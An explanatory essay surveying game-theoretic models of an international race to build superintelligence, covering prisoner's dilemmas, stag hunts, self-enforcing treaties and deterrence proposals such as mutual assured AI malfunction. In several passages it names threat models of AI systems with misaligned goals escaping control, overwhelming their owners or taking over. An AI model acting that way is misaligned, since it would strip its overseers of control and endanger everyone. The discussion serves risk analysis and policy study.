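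In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to dominate AI. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but concludes that they call for stronger rules.

### What else a decisive prize would mean

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the premises of the case for racing and work out what else follows from them. These premises are that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival.

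A government that believed all this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. If the United States were about to neutralise China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without much risk of war and reject them all. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project that size needs too much electricity, too many chips and too many people to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, in which neither side has the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to provide. If China can steal American methods, the lead disappears, and if it can't,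 it has more reason to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of the two countries in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and neither nuclear power is likely to bomb the other over apparently harmless computing. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligence.

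Most of these doubts weaken the case for racing too. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war over it, but also has no military reason to hurry towards it. However, a government could enter the race for commercial reasons and recognise the military threat only late. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be most likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, which is when there would be least time to negotiate.

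Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence implies a higher risk of losing control of it than supporters of racing admit, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system that can overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its owner. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up, so a decisive lead requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much stronger system.

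The third danger is a domestic coup, which would be much easier because the few officials or executives who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. A race increases this danger by rewarding secrecy and haste. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's position, since he wants an American victory for the sake of liberal democracy. It may do less to deter the people who would be in control, since they might see the extra power as a gain.

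Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt in which each state gets 10 if both restrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. With those numbers, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of restraining. Katzke and Futerman say that the argument holds even if states prefer joint restraint only slightly. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would need much more confidence that its rival will restrain. In the earlier example, where joint restraint was worth 4 and racing alone 3, a state needed to put the chance at two thirds.

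They also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system it builds. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. It builds because the risk of losing control is lower than the risk of Chinese dominance. If inspections persuaded it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent, it would stop.

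Their critique applies only to governments that want a decisive military advantage. They acknowledge that a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The White House's plan seeks commercial gains, which give China much less reason to go to war than a decisive military advantage would.

### Whether racing still pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while their rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They start with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the first table above and revise them in two steps.

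| A state's payoff if | The case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| it restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision rests mainly on the number of separate ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. AI systems with the wrong goals could take over. A small group could use obedient AI systems to seize power. A rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could lead to a general collapse. Competition could also push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines until nobody was in charge. If each of these independently had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Technical research that eliminated the first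 danger would reduce that only to about 19 per cent, because the others do not depend on AI systems having the wrong goals.

Laws and treaties could reduce some of the other dangers, but they take time, and racing leaves less of it. Racing also hurts technical research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are meant to show developers when a system is too dangerous to release, but they are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

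The second revision, from 4 to 3 for racing alone, reflects doubts that a lead would bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant, which is true in the strict sense, since a state gets 3 either way if its rival restrains itself. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. If the payoff for racing alone were lowered a little further, to 2.5, the game would become a stag hunt in which a state should restrain itself if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above two thirds. There is good reason to lower it, because a state that races alone runs some of the same risks as one that races against a rival.

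Their other argument does not depend on that change. They say that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing the rival that it is in danger and that mutual restraint is hopeless. Suppose the rival would restrain with probability 0.8 if it saw the state restrain, but with probability 0.3 if it saw the state race. With the final payoffs in the table, restraint has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing has one of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, racing would have the higher expected payoff, 2 against 1.8. So the argument holds only if the state's choice has a large enough effect on the rival's.

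Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many leading models. Rendall and colleagues, writing after the American statements of September 2026, still do not think China is clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. They worry that talk of a race could force China into one.

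The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) reads Chinese motives the opposite way, arguing that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. If so, China would rather race alone than have both countries hold back, and American restraint would not persuade it to do the same. NIPP compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. Those precedents show that cheating is possible, but not what Beijing intends now.

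### A model with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chosen payoffs with formulas. Two states either race to superintelligence or "pause", which here means showing restraint. Their choices depend on four quantities.

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology is safe, and 1 − W if its rival does.
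- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states if the winner loses control. If C is 5, that disaster is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how much the result of the race depends on chance.

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing the disaster, while one that restrains and wins has none. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter. Racing against a restrained rival improves a state's chances as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. If the leader and the laggard make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

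1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With two equal states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a state that races alone has an 82 per cent chance. If C is 5, the paper's formulas give a payoff for racing alone of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08.

| A state's payoff if | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
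| both restrain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| it restrains alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 5, it is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. When C is 10, each state does best to restrain whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. For equal states, the boundaries between these worlds are at about 1.6 and 8.9. Between these two values, a state needs much less trust in its rival as C rises. At a C of 2, it should restrain only if it thinks its rival is more than 79 per cent likely to restrain, but at 5 the threshold is 20 per cent.

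The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2, so the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader is likely to win without hurrying, so it gives up little by holding back. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if it also holds back and a 38 per cent chance if it races, so it may accept the danger of racing.

| What happens | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
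|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader restrains, laggard races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both restrain or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both restrain | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that the closer a military race is, the more sense a truce makes. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to sprint is strongest when the states are nearly equal. Their formulas partly support both claims. Equal states can maintain joint restraint once C exceeds 1.6, while an unequal pair needs C above 3.6. But equal states can also fall back into a race at any C up to 8.9, whereas the unequal pair has no reason to do so once C exceeds 3.6.

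A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has an even larger effect. If σ rises to 0.2, the boundaries move to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then raises a state's chance of winning only to 68 per cent. Convincing both governments that the loser would be left in peace, for example, could therefore make agreement easier without changing anybody's view of the danger.

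Under joint restraint in this model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe, so restraint is worth 0.5 to each. A permanent ban would instead be worth whatever a government thinks today's balance of power is worth, somewhere between safe victory and defeat. If careful development also carried some risk, the advantage of restraint over racing would shrink.

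### When the rival is already racing

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a state gains nothing by holding back once its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise much the same objection to their own argument. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and they consider such certainty unrealistic.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back against a racing rival reduces the danger only a little. The rival wins 82 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in 15 per cent of those cases, so the chance of disaster is about 12 per cent instead of 15. Holding back also cuts the restrained state's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 per cent to 18, which leaves it worse off than racing would unless C is above 8.9.

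The model also assumes that the race ends as soon as somebody wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might still build its own system. If it did, and each hurried system had an independent 15 per cent chance of causing disaster, two racers would be nearly twice as likely to cause one as a single racer. The table applies the three assumptions to the same pair of equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

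| Assumption | Danger if only the rival races | Danger if both race | Restraint is the best reply to a racer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any race brings the whole danger | 15% | 15% | never |
| Only the winner's haste matters | 12% | 15% | C is above 8.9 |
| Every hurried system adds its own danger | 15% | 28% | C is above 1.6 |

Much of the disagreement about whether to race therefore depends on what the disaster would be. If the first superintelligence might escape control and take over the world, a second would come too late to matter, and the first two rows are closer to the truth. The third row fits a danger that each careless project creates separately, such as an engineered pathogen leaking from a laboratory. Some of the other dangers on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list require two racers. A country that has stopped racing faces no competitive pressure to hand its decisions to machines,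 and a rival has less reason to start a preventive war against it.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. For equal states in the model above, restraint is rational regardless of what the rival does only if C is above 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is rational for a state that expects its rival to restrain too, and such a state would want evidence that its rival will. In a second Just Security essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

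### Who decides what the disaster costs

An obvious objection to all these models is that the modelers choose the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman get a forgiving stag hunt by making joint restraint worth 10, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce two payoffs by 1 each while warning readers to rely only on the order. Roussel and colleagues do better by showing which values lead to which result and leaving C open. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an account of their argument from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium now hold as a separate question.

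Even so, the result depends on their figure of 15 per cent for the risk of racing. They draw it from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, though the median forecast of human extinction was often around 5 per cent. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, equal states could keep to joint restraint only once C reached 2.9, instead of 1.6. At very low risks, states may have no common interest in restraint. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that both sides then prefer a joint race to a joint pause if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing.

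The other objection is that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues agree, but they think perceived danger is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw a risk to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. But citizens and diplomats do not decide how fast a country develops AI, and the American president dismisses the danger. Roussel and colleagues also concede that a party facing an election every few years may make choices that would be irrational for the country in the long run.

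Governments may also perceive the danger differently. One that sees little danger can draw a more worried one into a race, but in the model with equal states, a government that is worried enough will hold back. If Washington put C at 1 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would restrain itself and let Washington race alone. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the two presidents met in September 2026 that they did not need a formal agreement, only to acknowledge that AI "poses risks to both countries". Such a statement is easy to make, so each government would still have to judge whether the other believed it.

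## The view that institutions can change the incentives

Many scholars accept that racing is often each state's best choice as things stand, but they think governments can change the payoffs by agreeing on rules that make racing less attractive, reduce the losses of a state whose rival cheats, or let each side see what the other is doing. Since no higher authority can enforce such rules, supporters of this view have to explain why states would enforce them on each other.

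### Hardin's coercion and Ostrom's villages

Hardin thought it was useless to protect a commons by appealing to people's consciences. Nobody stops bank robbers that way, he wrote, and everyone accepts a flat ban on robbery. For lesser harms he preferred prices. A parking meter backed by fines leaves a driver free to stay all day but makes a long stay increasingly expensive. Hardin called all such measures coercion and recommended only those that a majority of the people affected had agreed to. People grumble about taxes, he said, but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour those with no conscience.

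A parking fine works like the penalty f in the treaty example above. A town can impose the fine even on drivers who voted against it, but governments can't do that to each other because a treaty binds only the states that choose to sign it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) considers another remedy, dividing shared resources into property and letting the owners bargain. This helped with coastal fisheries once states gained control of the waters up to 200 miles from their shores. But a danger that strikes everyone can't be divided into property, and bargains between states still need someone to enforce them.

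Elinor Ostrom studied people who manage commons themselves, such as fishers, farmers with shared irrigation canals and villagers with a shared forest. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes her search for the specific rules that made such groups succeed. She and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, but no rule worked everywhere. She then looked for broader features that lasting systems had and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. The table lists them, with a judgement on whether each would work among a few rival states developing a dangerous technology.

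| Design principle | Would it work among a few rival states? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Partly. States can list today's developers, but newcomers may appear and the danger has no boundary. |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | Yes, though the leader and the laggard will disagree about what is proportionate. |
| Most of the people affected help to make the rules | Yes for the developers, but many other states share the danger. |
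| Monitors who are users, or answer to them | Yes, if rivals admit each other's inspectors. |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches | Only if no single breach is decisive. |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes. |
| A government that lets users make their own rules | States already have this freedom, but no government backs them up. |
| Several layers of organisation where the resource is part of a larger system | Yes, because each government can regulate its own firms. |

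International agreements have no government above the parties, and this sets them apart from Ostrom's cases more than it seems to. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that Ostrom's groups lived in places where a central authority could at least potentially step in. At the fishery in Alanya, Turkey, one of Ostrom's best-known cases, national legislation had given a local cooperative authority over local fishing arrangements.

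Ostrom reports a review of more than 100 studies of the principles. Two thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. Her laboratory experiments give some idea of why. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less as more tokens went in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, and the Nash equilibrium was 64. Players who could not talk put in more than 64. Players who could talk face to face between rounds earned far more, although nobody could enforce a promise and they saw only the group's total.

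When players could pay to fine each other but could not discuss it, their earnings rose before subtracting the cost of fining but fell after subtracting it, because they fined too much. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the best possible return, even after paying for the fines. In Colombia, other researchers let some villagers talk and told others to obey an outside rule, with a one in 16 chance of inspection in each round. The villagers under the outside rule overused the resource more than those who could talk.

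These results suggest that rivals may keep rules they wrote themselves better than Hardin's herdsmen would. But no player could win a permanent advantage by cheating once. Ostrom also notes that the standard predictions roughly hold when players can't communicate and don't know each other's reputations.

### Reciprocity without a world government

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for cooperation between rivals in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He studied a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, in which a player shows restraint in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to Oye, Axelrod showed that Tit-for-Tat did better than the alternatives in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if players could reliably tell restraint from racing and respond in kind.

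Tit-for-Tat works badly when states make mistakes. If A races once by accident, B copies the race in the next round while A copies B's earlier restraint, and they swap roles every round after that. With the payoffs in the first table, each state alternates between 4 and 0, an average of 2, which is no better than a permanent race. Barrett prefers a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a state shows restraint unless it has raced less often than another player. After A's accident, B races once while A shows restraint, and then both show restraint again.

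Oye describes how governments can make such strategies work better by changing the payoffs, how long they deal with each other, and the number of players. A government can change the payoffs by reducing its own gain from cheating. For example, countries have stationed troops on an ally's exposed frontier, where the troops would be in danger if their own government broke its promise to defend the ally. Firms do something similar when they buy machinery that is useful only as long as a deal lasts. This reassures the partner but makes the government or firm more vulnerable if the partner cheats.

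Governments can also split a large bargain into small steps. Suppose an agreement with the payoffs in the first table is split into ten equal steps. At the last step, racing alone brings 0.4 and joint restraint 0.3, so a penalty of just over 0.1, perhaps only embarrassment, is enough to deter a state from cheating if it expects the other side to show restraint. Once the last step is safe, the earlier ones are too, because cheating on them would also put the remaining steps at risk. A single large bargain would need a penalty ten times as big. If a choice comes only once, Oye suggests linking it to something that comes up repeatedly, such as trade.

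Cooperation is harder among many states, because each extra state complicates negotiation and makes it more likely that one is short-sighted or too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity. Retaliation may also hurt states that did not cheat, which is why it can spread cheating instead of containing it. Clear rules can limit this. During the Cold War, Japan and the NATO countries had a list of militarily useful goods that they agreed not to sell to the Soviet Union, so a member that sold other goods gave the rest no reason to retaliate.

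Negotiating with fewer countries is easier, but Oye warns that it doesn't suit every problem. Two countries can open their markets to each other without anybody else, but an embargo may fail if one supplier doesn't join. Controlling a dangerous technology is more like an embargo, because one careless outsider may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Agreeing on the terms

The games described so far offer each state two choices, but states can write many different treaties. A treaty's limit could be high or low, and it could be equal for all states or proportional to what each already has. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states nearly always face a bargaining problem before they face an enforcement problem. In his model, two states must first choose between two deals, each better for a different state. They then play a repeated prisoner's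 dilemma under the chosen deal, and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats.

The enforcement stage works as follows. A deal gives one state a share z of the benefits each year and the other 1 − z. Without cooperation, each state loses c a year. A state that cheats gets a each year until the other notices and responds, which takes a detection lag of L years. The discount rate r measures how quickly future payoffs lose value, so a patient government has a low r. A state with share z keeps the deal if

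rL ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)).

With r = 0.1, a gain from cheating of a = 2, c = 1 and benefits shared equally between the two states, the deal survives a lag of up to 6.9 years. If a rises to 20, the longest safe lag is about nine months. A state with a small share is more tempted to cheat, so unequal deals are harder to enforce. In every case, a lower r (more patient states) allows a longer lag.

Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Each state holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and both lose c a year while they wait. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

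g/(r(1 + 2c − g)),

where g is the difference between what a state gets from its preferred deal and from the other one. Suppose the deals divide the benefits 0.7 to 0.3, so g is 0.4, and c is 1. The average wait is 1.5 years if r is 0.1, 3.1 years if r is 0.05 and 7.7 years if r is 0.02. A patient government expects to live with the terms for a long time, so better terms are worth more to it, and it loses little by waiting another year. A more dangerous race shortens the wait. If c is 5 and r is 0.1, the average falls to about four and a half months.

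Fearon also finds that states settle sooner if the gains from cooperating will last only a short time. This is a reason to start with temporary limits on a technology instead of a permanent treaty, unless governments expect the first terms to set the pattern for later ones. But a short agreement leaves less time to punish cheating.

States have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce. David Sacks's complaint that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise is therefore also a reason for Washington not to work out detailed terms. The two countries may have a common interest and still not negotiate seriously because they expect any deal to fail.

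### Treaties that enforce themselves

Barrett models how many states would join a treaty and stay in it if nobody could force them to. Suppose there are 100 states. Each state that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that restrains itself alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so none does. If all 100 restrain themselves, each gets 300 − 10 = 290, and the total is 29,000.

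Now suppose that each state can choose whether to join a treaty, and that the members then decide together whether to restrain. Three members would each get 9 − 10, or −1, so they would not restrain. Four members would each get 12 − 10, or 2, so they would. All four would stay, because if one left, the other three would stop restraining and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 12 as an outsider and would get 15 − 10, or 5, as a member.

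The treaty therefore has four members. They get 2 each and the 96 outsiders get 12 each, for a total of 1,160, or 4 per cent of what the states could achieve together.

If all 100 states joined a treaty, a state that left would get 297 instead of 290, so the members would need a threat to deter it. They might threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left. But the other 99 would still get 287 each if they kept the treaty, and 0 if they abandoned it, so they would be tempted to reconsider, like the ten states in the earlier example. Barrett therefore requires a treaty to be collectively rational, meaning that its members would not want to renegotiate a punishment when the time came to impose it. The threat of an endless race fails this test when many states have to carry it out.

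This also explains why the four-state pact in the earlier ten-state example was unstable. That example assumed that the other three would carry on after one left. In Barrett's model, they reconsider and may stop, since they would gain nothing by carrying on.

The number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/b, where c is the cost of restraint and b is the benefit that each restraining state gives every state. The table keeps c at 10 and varies b.

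| Benefit to every state from each restraining state | Members | Total with the treaty | Total if all restrain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1,160 | 29,000 | 4% |
| 1 | 11 | 990 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 34 | 680 | 2,000 | 34% |
| 0.1005 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Every state joins the treaty only when universal restraint is barely worth having. When the benefit is small, restraint is worthwhile for a member only if nearly every state restrains, so each state knows that the treaty will collapse if it leaves. When the benefit is large, a few members will restrain whatever the others do, and the rest can rely on them. If it were above 10, every state would restrain without a treaty. Barrett thinks the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was close to this last case for industrial countries, which gained enough from a ban to adopt one alone.

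A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed anything, and so is a good record of compliance. Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, which the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes attribute to a general norm of keeping agreements. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply that states avoid treaties that would demand much of them. Barrett's model assumes that members always comply, yet only four states join the treaty. He concludes that states staying outside treaties may be a larger problem than members breaking them, because custom requires a state to keep a treaty but not to sign one.

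The pattern also holds when states choose how much to cooperate, rather than whether to. In an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten states each choose how much pollution to cut. A stable treaty has three members and raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000. Barrett (1994) had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties could also do little in a repeated game.

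The prospects are better for a technology that only a few states can build. In the example above, four states could sustain full cooperation if they were the only ones in the world. In Barrett's model, two patient states can always sustain it, but three may not be able to. If each state's restraint costs it 4 and gives every state 3, including itself, three states that all restrain get 5 each. If one leaves, the other two still gain 2 each by restraining, so they continue, and the one that left gets 6 instead of 5. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, says that three countries are "too many" for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others.

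In Barrett's model, states are identical and can punish a defector only by ending their own restraint. A few unequal states might use other penalties, such as trade sanctions, which he thinks could support larger treaties. His result also depends on members being able to renegotiate quickly. The economists Eugen Kováč and Robert Schmidt showed in 2017 that large treaties can survive if a defection causes a costly delay before states can reach a new long-term agreement. The threat is then believable because no state has to prolong the damage deliberately.

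### When the game can end

All these threats have little force if a decisive technology or a disaster leaves no later round in which to carry them out. Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in the repeated version of their model. In each round, both governments choose whether to restrain or race. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. Otherwise it arrives, they receive the payoffs described earlier, and the game ends.

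While they wait, the countries also earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let R be each country's return per round if both restrain, J its return if both race, and T the return of a country that races alone. If the governments agree to restrain and threaten to race until the end after any breach, the agreement holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(R − J) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(T − J).

The left side is what a government loses by cheating. This includes the catastrophic cost c and the difference between the interim returns of joint restraint and a joint race in each further round without AGI. There are p/(1 − p) such rounds on average, or 9 if p is 0.9. The right side is what the government gains before its rival can respond, which is a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

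With the earlier figures (a prize of 8, x at 0.25 and c at 1), racing is dominant when the governments choose only once. If we also set R at 1, J at 0.5 and T at 1.5, the condition becomes 1 + 0.5p/(1 − p) > 2(1 − p) + p, which is true whenever p is above 0.5. Joint restraint can therefore survive if AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in any one round. Without the threat it could not survive at any p, because a country that raced alone would do better both before AGI arrived and when it did.

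The table gives the highest chance of arrival per round at which the agreement still holds. That maximum is lower when the prize is larger or the interim cost of racing is smaller.

| Prize | A joint race returns 0.5 per round | A joint race returns 0.9 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 21% | 12% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |

With a prize of 200, which is closer to the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner expects, the threat works only if governments think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The length of a round also matters, because a round is in effect the time a government needs to discover a breach and respond to it. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year and the prize is 8. If governments can respond only once a year, the threat fails. If inspections let them respond every three months, the chance that AGI arrives in any one round falls to about 20 per cent,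 and the threat works even when each three-month round brings only a quarter of the yearly returns.

The model depends on joint restraint (R) bringing better interim returns than a joint race (J), at least if the wait is long. This could be true if racing causes accidents or wastes money on duplicated work. But the White House expects great economic benefits from moving fast, and a government that agreed might put J above R. If J is 1.1, the prize is 8 and the other figures stay the same, the threat fails at every value of p. A longer wait then doesn't help, because each extra round adds to the gains from racing.

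Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, but they acknowledge that the chance of AGI arriving may rise as research accumulates. If both governments can foresee the round in which that chance will pass 50 per cent, they will race from that round on. Expecting this, they will also race in every earlier round, as they would if both knew which round was last. They can avoid this if both put c above 2, because even a round in which AGI is certain to arrive is then a stag hunt, in which they can show restraint if they trust each other.

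## The view that threats work better than agreements

Treaties between rivals lack believable punishments, so some strategists would establish the threat of punishment first and negotiate a treaty later, if at all. In their view, which is modeled on nuclear deterrence, rivals hold back because each can stop or hurt the other and both know it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades aiming thousands of them at each other.

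### Nuclear deterrence as a game

Building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma even when using them is not. In an example from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building costs 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, so it ends at 1 and the rival at −2. If both build, neither can take anything and each ends at −1. If neither builds, each stays at 0. Building is the dominant strategy, so both states build and end up worse off than if neither had.

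A state that uses its weapons also risks retaliation. In the illustrative payoffs below, a state loses 100 if only its rival attacks.

| A state's payoff if | Retaliation would be heavy | Retaliation would be light | Retaliation would be impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| it attacks alone | −50 | −5 | 5 |
| neither attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both attack | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| only its rival attacks | −100 | −100 | −100 |

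When retaliation would be heavy, the game is a stag hunt, and a state does better by attacking only if it thinks its rival is more than 71 per cent likely to attack. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the rival's weapons, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. If it could destroy all of them, attacking is the dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling illustrated the fear of surprise attack with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling concluded that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Missiles in submarines make both sides safer, because an attacker can't find them all. A shield over a country's cities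 is more alarming, because the country could attack and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions as a precedent for AI.

Retaliation would not undo an attack, so a rival may doubt that a government would retaliate, especially over a small provocation. Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still put its forces on alert, and each such step raises the risk of a war that neither side chose.

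A larger disaster makes nuclear deterrence stronger. Suppose a first strike has probability π of disarming the rival and winning a prize V, and otherwise brings a disaster of size D. Striking is worthwhile only if V is larger than D(1 − π)/π. When π is one tenth, the prize must be more than nine times as large as the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a race to AGI in which the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot strike back. In that model, waiting doesn't change the chance of a global catastrophe, so D drops out of the state's decision. Similarly, c dropped out in the model by Abraham and colleagues when a state faced a racer. A threat could still deter such a race if the rival could carry it out before the technology was finished.

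### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a threat of this kind, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. The state's response could escalate from covert interference to cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. If each state expects the other to stop it, neither has much reason to attempt such a project.

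They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It would also bring a high risk of losing control, because people would supervise very little of the work. A state could still develop AI in less dangerous ways.

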